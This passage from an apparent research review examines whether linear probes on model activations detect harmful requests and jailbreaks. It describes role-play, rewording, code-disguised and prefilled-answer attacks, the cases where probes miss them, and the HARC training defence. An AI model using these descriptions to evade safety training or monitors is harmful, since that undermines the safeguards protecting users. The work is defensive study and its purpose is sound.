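- A classifier that only counts words and short phrases, with no access to the language model, was usually more than 95% accurate on new examples from its own training collections.
- When GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept the grammar, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, the probes recognised only 8–37% of the results as harmless.
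- When GPT-4o then reworded these harmless requests, the probes recognised 83–100% of them as harmless.
- On the harmless XSTest questions, the probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time.

The rewording result is the most informative because the requests stayed harmless and only their phrasing changed. These probes had learned to recognise how harmful collections phrase their requests, along with certain alarming words. The word-counting result adds less because it shows only that the training task could be solved using words alone, and a probe might have solved it another way. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used a similar word-based control on a different task, catching unsafe texts that a safety classifier had missed. The control's detection rate was at least 21.6 percentage points lower than that of a probe on the classifier's internal state.

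Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They ruled out some other explanations by testing the first, middle and last layers and three types of classifier, all of which gave poor results on new data. But they did not vary how diverse the training data was. With one harmful collection and one harmless one, any difference in style between the two predicts the label, and nothing in the training penalizes a probe for using it. Doda's last-token probes, trained on different data, caught over 99% of the AdvBench requests.

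When Wang and colleagues asked three language models directly whether each request was safe, the models did much better than the probes. They answered correctly on 96.5–100% of requests, including the two harmful collections that the probes had failed on. A model can therefore classify these requests as harmful. But it may do so only when asked, so the result doesn't show that the classification was already easy to read at the last token of the request.

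### Training on more sources

More varied training data helps considerably. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 17 datasets of attacks and harmless text, trained a linear probe on all but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. For the other three models in the main comparison, the gap was between 8 and 16.5 points. These losses are serious, but much smaller than those in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

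Some of the gap probably comes, again, from the probe learning to identify which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier given a single activation identified the correct dataset out of 17 89% of the time. When Fomin removed the directions that best identify the dataset, the probe did slightly worse on new data, so these directions seem to overlap with those that indicate harm. The probe also caught more HarmBench requests at the last token of the full prompt (65%) than at the last token of the user's message (43%).

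David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used the same leave-one-out method on newer models as well. They measured how many attacks a probe catches when it may flag only 1% of harmless prompts. They also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activation there. The software removes the instruction before the model answers. The table gives results for WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks kept out of training.

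| Model | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.917 | 18.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.954 | 12.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.960 | 7.8% | 35.3% |

On Gemma, the probe caught fewer than one jailbreak in twelve despite an AUROC of 0.960. Adding the instruction more than doubled the number of jailbreaks caught on Llama and more than quadrupled it on Gemma. But the instruction, like a direct question, gives the model an extra task, so the improvement shows what the model can compute about the request, not what was readable without the instruction.

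The other improvement, which needs no such instruction, is to train probes that read every token of the prompt and combine the results, as David and Fomin did. On Llama, these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.920–0.934 over nine unseen collections, compared with 0.898 for a single-token probe. One of them relied on the highest-scoring tokens, much like the rule that flagged every harmless question in Doda's test. Such a rule can evidently work better when the probe is trained on all token positions.

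Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on disguised requests. They placed a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one in the same wrapper, using 257 public jailbreak templates and four ways of encoding text. Since both versions share the wrapper, a probe can't separate them by recognising it. On Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with up to a million labelled examples, the probes' error fell steadily as the models grew. Doda's experiment lacked this comparison, which indicates that activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones inside a jailbreak template. But because these probes were trained on disguised requests, the result doesn't show that a probe trained on plain ones would find the same signal.

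### Attack types kept out of training

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether what a probe learns from some jailbreaks carries over to others. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which gave 10,800 prompts including the original requests. They ran these on five models and trained probes to predict from the last prompt token whether the model would give a harmful answer. For each of the ten most successful attacks, they also trained probes without that attack and then tested them on it.

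| Model | Linear probe, known attacks | Linear probe, unseen attacks | Small neural network, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 77% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 64% | 55% |
| Ministral-8B | 89% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 41% | 51% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the balanced data for known attacks. So on most of the models, the probes had learned little that helped with an unfamiliar attack, and a more flexible probe was usually no better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. They also used their probes to edit activations. Edits with the neural-network probe could raise average compliance with harmful requests from 21.0% to 41.0%, or lower it to 4.8%, so at least some of what the probes had learned affects the models' behavior.

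Every request in the study by Kirch and colleagues was harmful, and the probes had to predict which ones the model would answer. A perfect detector of harm would label them all harmful, so it would do no better than guessing at this task. The results are therefore evidence about how jailbreaks produce compliance, not evidence that each attack has its own representation of harm. The researchers also note that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

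Even classifiers that predict success may transfer better between similar attacks. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Llama's internal signals and reached an AUROC of 0.875 on a type of wrapper it had not trained on. They used only five types, all based on templates and applied to the same requests, so the test was easier than one across 35 quite different methods. On WildJailbreak, the AUROC was 0.725.

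Luo and colleagues trained a second detector to recognise harmful requests from the model's attention patterns. Its AUROC fell from 0.936 on plain requests to 0.803 on wrapped ones, which fits the earlier evidence that some jailbreaks weaken the harm signal itself. At a false-positive rate of 5.7%, it blocked 42.5% of the wrapped requests that Llama would have refused or answered harmlessly, but only 4 of the 27 that produced harmful answers. Doda's detection rates cover all disguised prompts, whether or not they would have worked, so such a probe could catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones.

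At the prompt stage, premise 4 fails for probes trained on plain requests, and broader training has not yet fixed this at a low false-positive rate. These misses don't show that the model lacks a representation of harm. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also applies to the last-token activation, so a different probe may be able to read what the first one misses there, or a probe may be able to read it at an earlier token.

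## The same jailbreaks read at the prompt and during the answer

If the necessity argument is right, then once the model starts to answer, a detector should catch many of the jailbreaks it missed at the prompt. In the most direct test so far, Chua and colleagues took jailbreaks that worked on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured harm the same way at the prompt and during the answer. Two of their three attacks matched the prediction, and the third matched it only in part.

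### How the four directions are built

The study uses one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal at each stage. At the prompt stage, harmfulness comes from the last token of the request and refusal from a marker after it, much as in the work of Zhao, Huang and colleagues. The response stage needs three groups of answers: harmless answers to ordinary requests, refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers. Because the models would normally refuse to write the harmful answers, Chua and colleagues deleted the refusal direction while the models wrote them. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and then over each group, and took two differences:

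$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} = \frac{\bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}} \rVert}$$

The refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of reply to harmful requests, so the subject of the requests should mostly cancel out. It doesn't cancel out in the harmfulness direction, because the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations.

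The 32-token window covers about 25 words. In the paper's example of a harmful answer, these words contain an agreement to help, a restatement of the request and the start of the first step. The harmfulness direction therefore mostly reflects how harmful answers begin, before they get to the dangerous details.

The angle between the two directions reveals something else about what they measure. At layer 27, their cosine is 0.27 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. From the definitions,

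$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \cdot (\bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}) = \lVert \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}} \rVert \, \cos(v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}}, v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}})$$

The cosine is positive, so the average refusal lies further along the harmfulness direction than the average harmful answer. For example, suppose the mean activations are $(0, 0)$ for harmless answers, $(3, 0)$ for harmful answers and $(5, 2)$ for refusals. The harmfulness direction is then $(1, 0)$, the cosine is 0.71, and the harmfulness scores are 0, 3 and 5.

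A refusal contains nothing dangerous, but it responds to a harmful request, just as a harmful answer does. So the harmfulness direction may measure harm in the request as much as harm in what the model is writing.

The harmfulness direction also differs between the prompt and the answer. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27, so a probe using the prompt direction would pick up little of the harmfulness signal in the answer. The two directions are more closely aligned in Llama.

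### Two attacks that rejoin ordinary harmful answers

Chua and colleagues measured how far the activations from three types of successful jailbreak lay along each direction. The table shows the results at layer 27 of Llama.

| Input | Harmfulness at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt | During the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High on both |
| Role-play | High | Suppressed | With the plain harmful answers |
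| Rewording by another model | Below harmless requests | Active | With the plain harmful answers |
| Request hidden in code | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Weaker on both, in a separate region |

The role-play result agrees with the experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues, in which most of the harm signal remained at the request. The rewording attack is stronger evidence for the necessity argument because it lowered the prompt's harmfulness score below that of harmless requests at nearly every layer, yet the model's answers still scored like other harmful answers.

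Oddly, the rewording attack worked while the refusal direction was active. Chua and colleagues summarise their results as showing that successful attacks suppress refusal at the prompt, but this one evidently worked without doing so. This exception may also explain an apparent conflict with Yin and colleagues, whose successful attacks included the same kind of rewording and left a strong signal in the middle layers. They measured that signal along a refusal direction, the one that rewording leaves active.

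The pattern is less clear on Qwen. One part of the appendix describes the reworded prompts as scoring moderate to high on both directions, while another reports negative harmfulness scores on both models. The two descriptions may refer to different layers.

Chua and colleagues also found that the refusal direction becomes active while the model writes harmful answers, and they interpret this as a refusal signal that comes too late. The positive cosine is a simpler explanation. By the same arithmetic as above, harmful answers must on average lie further along the refusal direction than harmless ones, whether or not the model is about to refuse.

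TrajGuard, the detector that measures distances to regions of harmless and harmful instructions, provides independent evidence for the shift between stages. Liu and colleagues found that jailbreak activations often overlapped with the harmless region at the end of the prompt, then moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote. This happened almost at once on Vicuna-7B, but Llama-2-7B's activations stayed on the harmless side for more than 37 tokens. An average over the first 32 tokens would have missed most of the shift on that model.

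### From separate averages to a detector

The claim that harm resurfaces during the answer rests on two attacks, plus a partial result for a third. Chua and colleagues left out optimised token strings because Arditi and colleagues had already studied them. Chua's group later tested their training method against persuasion and nested fiction but did not measure either attack along the four directions.

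They also read each group's answers at the token where that group's signal peaks. A detector couldn't choose the token this way during a live answer, because the answer's group wouldn't be known. The appendix they cite for this choice of token compares layers, not tokens, so it doesn't show where the peaks are or how far the signal falls elsewhere. It does show that the pattern isn't limited to one layer. On Llama, plain harmful answers and those from the role-play and rewording attacks scored high for harmfulness from layer 8 to layer 28.

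A larger gap is that the study reports no threshold and no false-positive rate for the response-stage signal. Groups can look well separated on average and still be hard to tell apart one answer at a time. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful answers both follow bell curves with the same spread (standard deviation):

| Distance between the averages, in spreads | AUROC | Harmful answers caught at 1% false positives |
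|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

Halving the strength of a signal can cut detection by more than half. If plain harmful answers were four standard deviations away from harmless ones and the code attack's answers were two, a detector would catch 95% of the plain harmful answers and 37% of the code attack's.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues' safety probe measures how readily the model would call its own answer illegal and unethical. They varied the probe's threshold on the original models and counted how many harmless XSTest questions it blocked at each setting. The percentages are the share of attacks that ended in a safe output, averaged over three attack types.

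| Threshold | Qwen2.5-7B, safe outputs | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless questions blocked | Mistral-7B, safe outputs | Mistral-7B, harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75.1% | 10 of 250 | 69.5% | 2 of 250 |
| 1.5 | 84.7% | 15 | 80.4% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 90.3% | 23 | 87.4% | 17 |
| 2.5 | 93.1% | 38 | 93.1% | 51 |

On Mistral, moving from 2.0 to 2.5 increased protection by less than six points and tripled the number of harmless questions blocked. A plot of two well-separated groups does not show this tradeoff.

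Thresholds can also fail on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that prompt probes kept a similar AUROC when moved from a base model to two models derived from it, even though training rotated the safety direction by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold set on one dataset didn't work well on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sound harmful.

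### Requests hidden in code

The code attack presents a harmful request as a programming task, and the answer is usually code too. On both models, the attack's prompts overlapped with harmless ones, and on Llama their harmfulness scores stayed near zero at every layer. During the answer, harmfulness scores rose to a moderate level, while refusal scores were negative in Llama's late layers and near zero in Qwen's.

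Chua and colleagues interpret this inconsistently. In their main analysis, the code answers separate from harmless ones, and they conclude in an appendix that the model partially recognises the harm. But when discussing limitations, they say models treat the code attack as fully benign at both stages. If that were true, the attack would be a counterexample to their general claim that a model recognises harmful content while writing it, and to premise 2 of the necessity argument, which requires the model to represent the content as harmful.

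A weak score along the harmfulness direction doesn't show that the model fails to represent the harm, since it may represent it along another direction. The harmfulness direction comes from answers to plain requests, which are mostly prose, and a dangerous program could differ from a harmless one along a different direction. That would count against a strict version of premise 3, which says that all attacks share one representation, but a detector trained on both code and prose could still work.

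The timing may also differ. A program often starts with routine setup, so its first 32 tokens may contain less of the harmful content than the opening of an ordinary answer. Reading at the peak token would correct for this only if the search for the peak extended far enough into the answer.

Alternatively, the harm signal may have been weaker because the answers to the code attack were less harmful. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and these averaged about 2.4 on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. Chua and colleagues measured only successful attacks, but some of those answers may still have been vague or incomplete. If so, a weaker harm signal would be accurate, and the code attack would not be an exception.

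However, even the moderate signal may reflect the code format rather than harm, because the harmless group consisted of ordinary conversations and included no harmless requests in that format. The role-play and rewording jailbreaks also lack a matching control, but their answers look more like those in ordinary conversations.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, explains why the distinction matters in practice. If an encoding leaves the representation of harm intact but stops the model from acting on it, developers need to repair the link between recognition and refusal; if it degrades the representation itself, they need more or better safety data. The study tried to separate the two cases with a probe but withdrew the attempt. By a standard permutation test, the probe would have appeared to read harm in fourteen encodings, but only two passed a comparison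 with encodings that the model could not decode. Tests on obfuscated code need a similarly strict control.

There is some evidence that a detector can pick up code attacks during the answer, since the activation alarm Liu and colleagues built for TrajGuard went off for some of them. But it also raised many false alarms, so it may not have been responding to harm.

On present evidence, detectors built from plain harmful text only partly work on the code attack. It is still unclear whether the attack is an exception to the argument that a model must represent harm internally to produce harmful output. Chua and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so other researchers could compare harmful and harmless requests in the same code format, token by token.

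### Training the model to act on what it recognises

If a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, one remedy is to link recognition to refusal. Chua and colleagues designed their training method, HARC, to make the harmfulness and refusal directions active at the same time on harmful inputs. An attack that suppresses only one of them should fail.

Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the same for refusal. The losses on harmful and harmless requests are

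$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.5. One copy of these losses reads the prompt, and another reads the average over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals of harmful requests and keep its output on harmless requests close to the original. The method applies the losses at two to four layers, chosen where harmfulness and refusal are most separate and where each concept's prompt and response directions agree best. It recomputes the directions every 200 steps, since training changes the activations they describe.

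Some made-up values show how the loss treats harmful requests that resemble the three attacks:

| Request | $p_{\text{harm}}$ | $p_{\text{ref}}$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a plain harmful request | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Like role-play | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Like rewording | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Like code | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The formula raises each direction independently, so any link between them has to emerge during training. After training, the two directions were much better aligned in the chosen layers.

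Some attacks produce no harm signal at the prompt, only during the answer, so Chua and colleagues judged that the prompt-side loss would not be enough and added the response-side loss.

The table gives harm scores for four attacks before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 | 0.785 → 0.008 | 0.605 → 0.047 |
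| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 | 0.788 → 0.005 | 0.647 → 0.095 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 | 0.213 → 0.000 | 0.208 → 0.013 |
| Code | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |
| Average | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.523 → 0.148 |

The average fell 4.67-fold on the smaller Llama and 4.75-fold on the smaller Qwen, with almost no loss of general ability. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. Excluding the code attack, the average fell about 17-fold on Llama and 11-fold on Qwen, but for the code attack alone the reduction was only about 1.2-fold on each.

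Chua and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but define them in an appendix as average judge scores, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. The same applies to the circuit-breaker results from this comparison. With 100 requests per attack, such averages should often fall between whole percentages, as the original models' scores do, but every HARC score on the two smaller models is a whole percentage. This may just be rounding. If those scores instead count only fully successful answers, the comparison overstates HARC's benefit, because the average score is always at least as high as the percentage of fully successful answers. HARC's scores on the larger models don't have this pattern. Compared with the smaller models, they fell by similar or greater factors on Llama and by somewhat smaller ones on Qwen.

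The explanation that Chua and colleagues offer for the weak result on code doesn't fit their formula. They argue that the loss has almost no effect on an activation at right angles to both directions, because its gradient grows with the activation's component along them. For a cosine $p$ below the margin, however, the size of the gradient with respect to the activation $h$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 - p^2}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

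which is largest when $p$ is 0. So the loss would push hardest on inputs like the code attack, if the training included any. But the harmful training requests came from the circuit-breaker set, with no prompts from the code attack's test set. HARC more likely failed on code because what it learned from plain requests didn't carry over. Ordinary refusal training on the same data actually raised the code attack's score, from 0.350 to 0.455 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.505 on Qwen.

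When the researchers followed HARC with training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, the code attack became less successful. On the smaller Llama, its score fell to 0.060, though refusals of XSTest questions rose to 10.0%. On the smaller Qwen, the score fell to 0.190, but the other three attacks became more successful than with HARC alone.

### Whether the response-side loss helps

Chua and colleagues trained versions of HARC with only the prompt-side loss, only the response-side loss, or neither, to find out what each contributes. These three versions and the full HARC, all shown below, include the two terms for refusal text and harmless output. The average covers rewording, persuasion and code.

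| Version | Llama: average | Llama: code | Llama: XSTest refusals | Qwen: average | Qwen: code | Qwen: XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither direction loss | 0.233 | 0.390 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 0.490 | 9.6% |
| Prompt side only | 0.120 | 0.270 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 0.270 | 5.7% |
| Response side only | 0.113 | 0.220 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 0.330 | 10.4% |
| Both | 0.120 | 0.290 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 0.340 | 2.6% |

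The prompt-side and response-side losses each reduce harm a good deal on their own. Adding the response-side loss to the prompt-side loss left average harm unchanged on Llama and made it slightly worse on Qwen, but both models refused fewer harmless questions, about one fewer in 250 on Llama and eight fewer in 250 on Qwen.

The code attack's harm signal appears in the response, so the response-side loss should have helped most against this attack. On Llama, the response-only version did have the lowest code score. On Qwen, the prompt-only version had the lowest, even though the attack's prompts look harmless there. On both models, the code score was higher with both losses than with the prompt-side loss alone. With one training run per version and 100 requests per attack, differences of this size may be noise. They don't support the appendix's conclusion that using both losses is what protects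 against attacks that hide harm at the prompt.

The response-side loss may not have trained on harmful answers. Chua and colleagues describe training data that pairs each harmful request with a refusal. If the loss was computed on the model's activations during those refusals, it strengthened a signal in text that was already safe, and HARC never tested whether a model can learn to stop when it recognises harm in its own answer. Chua and colleagues also did not delete the response-side harmfulness direction to see whether the model could still write harmful answers without it, which should be impossible if the necessity argument is right.

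## Prefilled answers: the model reads harm and complies anyway

To prefill an answer, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, usually a phrase of agreement, and the model continues from there. The request stays the same, whereas the jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues measured all change it. Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its answers, and Zou and colleagues note that some commercial services allowed it too.

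In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, independent researcher Alex Kwon trained a linear probe for each model to separate plain harmful requests, taken from AdvBench, from everyday instructions. The probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt. Kwon then gave the models plain harmful requests with and without a short prefilled phrase.

| Model | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, prefilled answer | Average probe score of the requests answered |
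|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% | Not given |
| Phi-3-medium, 14B | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

Harmless instructions scored between 0.04 and 0.12 on the four smaller models. Kwon detected refusals by matching stock phrases, which could mistake an evasive reply for compliance, so Kwon also checked 50 answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave under attack. Of the 48 that weren't refusals, 45 contained harmful content.

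These are mostly small models, and the attack was weaker on the two largest. But *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports the same vulnerability across a diverse set of recent open models. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, also refused less than 25% of harmful requests once its answer contained 100 tokens of harmful text.

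### Why the attack cannot change the reading at the prompt

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, requests the model answered scored 0.975 on the probe, and requests it refused scored 0.966. Most of this result follows from the order in which a transformer computes, so we learn little about jailbreaks from it. Later tokens cannot change activations computed for earlier ones, so the activations over the request are identical with and without the prefilled answer.

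Kwon acknowledges this. The comparison between 0.975 and 0.966 is also less informative than it looks. The model refused almost nothing under attack, so the "refused" group consists of harmful requests without the attack. Both figures are therefore averages over plain AdvBench requests and could hardly have differed much. The experiment does show that these models strongly represent the harm in such requests, and that a strong representation isn't enough to make them refuse.

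A detector at the prompt stage catches a request with a prefilled answer exactly as often as the same request without one, so it has the advantage here, though it is often the one that fails on disguised requests. Kwon's probe flagged all the attacked requests and none of the everyday instructions, but that is its ordinary accuracy on plain requests from a familiar collection.

The probe was much worse on unfamiliar requests. Its average score was 0.97 on AdvBench but 0.49 on the unsafe requests in XSTest, and it flagged 12% of the XSTest questions that only sound harmful. Training on a second collection of harmful requests raised its average score on the unsafe requests to 0.89 but raised false alarms to 64%. The AUROC on XSTest barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.78, so the extra data seems to have raised the scores of both groups without separating them any better.

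The probe responds to more than alarming words, since AdvBench requests scored 0.983 with such words and 0.982 without them. It may still be responding to how AdvBench phrases its requests, just as the probes of Wang and colleagues responded to the phrasing in their training collections.

A weaker prefilled phrase gives a more informative test because the model can still refuse. With one such phrase, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The probe's harm score predicted these refusals with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, while the length of the request and the number of alarming words had almost no predictive value. So the representation of harm probably influences refusal, and a strong prefilled phrase outweighs it. However, the sample was small, and the requests also differed in topic and severity.

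### Adding the harm signal back during the answer

Even if the model still represents the harm at the request, the signal may be missing where the answer begins. Kwon tested this by editing activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B during attacked answers. The first edit replaced the whole activation at the start of the answer with the average activation from harmful requests, which made the model refuse again up to 100% of the time. The average from harmless requests had the same effect, because either replacement breaks the continuation and this model then falls back on refusing.

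The second edit added only the harmfulness direction, at layer 12. The model then refused 48% of the harmful requests, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same length. It also refused 12% of harmless requests. When the direction came from a separate set of requests, the figures were 42% and 13%. About 30 percentage points of the effect are therefore specific to the harmfulness direction. However, the random directions varied widely, and at least one restored refusal 60% of the time, more often than the harmfulness direction did.

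Kwon then varied where to add the direction within the first 22 tokens of the answer, which were the prefilled words and the first 18 tokens the model wrote.

| Tokens edited | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |

The study takes its title from this result, but the first half includes the prefilled words. In another run, editing the prefilled words and the model's first few tokens restored refusal 57% of the time, while editing only the model's own tokens restored it at most 3% of the time. The edit therefore works mainly by changing how the model processes the prefilled words. Strengthening the harm signal only on the model's own tokens, which are the ones the necessity argument is about, had almost no effect.

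A different edit was more effective. Kwon averaged the activations from early in the model's ordinary refusals, subtracted the same average for attacked answers, and added the difference early in new attacked answers. Refusals rose to 74%, compared with 0% for a random vector of the same length, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. On Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69% with this procedure and 2% with a random vector. But the difference contains everything that distinguishes writing a refusal from writing a compliant answer, and harm may be a small part of it.

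### Blocking attention to the prefilled words

As the model writes, each new token can attend to the prefilled words. Kwon blocked these links to find out whether the attack depends on them. If a token gives an earlier token $j$ the raw score $s_j$, the attention weight is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Adding $\ln(1-\lambda)$ to the score multiplies the numerator by $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1$ removes the link. The other weights then grow so that they still add up to 1. The prefilled words received about 8% of the attention on average, so blocking them increases the other weights by about 9%. As a control, Kwon blocked other prompt tokens that together received about the same share.

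| Links blocked in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals | Answers with harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| To the prefilled words, early in the answer | 24% | 18% |
| To the prefilled words, later in the answer | 4% | 53% |
| To the prefilled words, throughout | 29% | 3% |
| To other tokens, early in the answer | 1% | 50% |

The harmful answer depends on attention to the prefilled words, mostly during its first few tokens. Phi-3-mini gave nearly the same refusal rates. When attention to those words was blocked throughout generation, only 3% of answers contained harmful instructions, and 29% were refusals. About two thirds were neither, so the model more often failed to answer coherently than refused.

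The test can't show how the attack begins, because blocking later links doesn't affect the first new token, which the model computes from the activation at the last prefilled word.

### The same test on models without safety training

These results have two possible explanations. The prefilled words may suppress a safety mechanism, which recovers when the model can no longer attend to them. Or the model may simply be continuing the text as it would any other, and blocking its attention to the opening disrupts the continuation.

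To choose between them, Kwon repeated the experiment on base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking early attention to the prefilled words reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. On the 7B base model, blocking reduced it from 68% to 30%, while the control reduced it only to 66%. Base models have no safety mechanism to suppress, yet they depend on the prefilled words in the same way, so Kwon attributes most of the attack's effect to ordinary text continuation.

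Safety training gave the model a tendency to refuse when compliance became less likely, though a fairly weak one in this setting. When blocking made the compliant continuation less likely in the chat model, 24% of the lost probability went to words that begin a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model.

Another of Kwon's checks fits the same explanation. In this check, the prefilled text began by agreeing to a harmful request but then introduced a harmless answer. The model continued from that text instead of addressing the request. It almost never refused, and none of its answers contained harmful instructions.

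Base models may have had more safety training than the experiment assumes. The LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* (2024) reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In two of the base models, deleting a refusal direction removed most of the refusals. Recent base models are also trained partly on text that chat models selected or wrote. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), chat versions of Qwen2 filtered the training data for Qwen2.5 and generated some of it.

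This weakens the control but probably doesn't invalidate it. How often a base model refuses depends heavily on whether the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. One commenter on the post found that Pythia-12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format and all of them when the prompt also described a polite, helpful assistant. Kwon's base models received plain text without a chat format and wrote harmful content about two thirds of the time.

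In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, blocking the prefilled words early in the answer removed the harmful instructions, which still appeared in 23% of control answers. But it did not increase refusals, which were at 20% compared with 24% under the attack alone. One would expect this if refusal is only one of several things a model may do once the continuation breaks down.

Text continuation may also explain why safety training leaves this gap. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the assumption that after some point $t_c$ in an answer, a base model is nearly certain of each next token:

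$$p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

They prove that the effect of a small change in the model's parameters on these later predictions is then at most $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, for some constant $C$. If the training example is a refusal, the base model can already predict the rest from its first few words, so there is little left to learn. Training therefore mostly changes how answers begin, and the model gets little practice at abandoning a harmful answer that is already under way.

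With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.14C$, which is restrictive. But when Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, the probability of the next token rose after the first few words and levelled off at around 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $C$ and restricts nothing. The measurements support the general tendency, both for harmful answers and for refusals, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

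In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give safety training a more active role, because in causal tests on two 7B chat models they found some attention heads that make the model more likely to continue and others that make it more likely to refuse.

### Reading harm far into the answer

This attack doesn't change a reading taken at the prompt, but if the necessity argument is right, there should also be a signal during the answer. Zhang and colleagues looked for one in long answers from harmful and harmless conversations. They applied one set of linear probes to the activation at the latest token of the answer. For another set, they paused the answer, inserted the marker tokens that normally introduce a reply, and used the activation there. The probes at the markers were over 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations in every model family they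 tried, substantially better than the probes at the latest token.

They then tested the marker probes on prefilled answers. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests in each of four collections. The probe flagged at least 99.7% of these requests, but only 0.4% of harmless XSTest questions. Letting the model continue from the inserted markers also restored refusals, and in Claude Sonnet 4 the refusal rate returned to over 95%.

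Safety training teaches models to start their refusals right after these markers, so a probe there might detect a coming refusal instead of harm. But the probe also worked almost perfectly on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse after the markers, which suggests that it detects more than a coming refusal.

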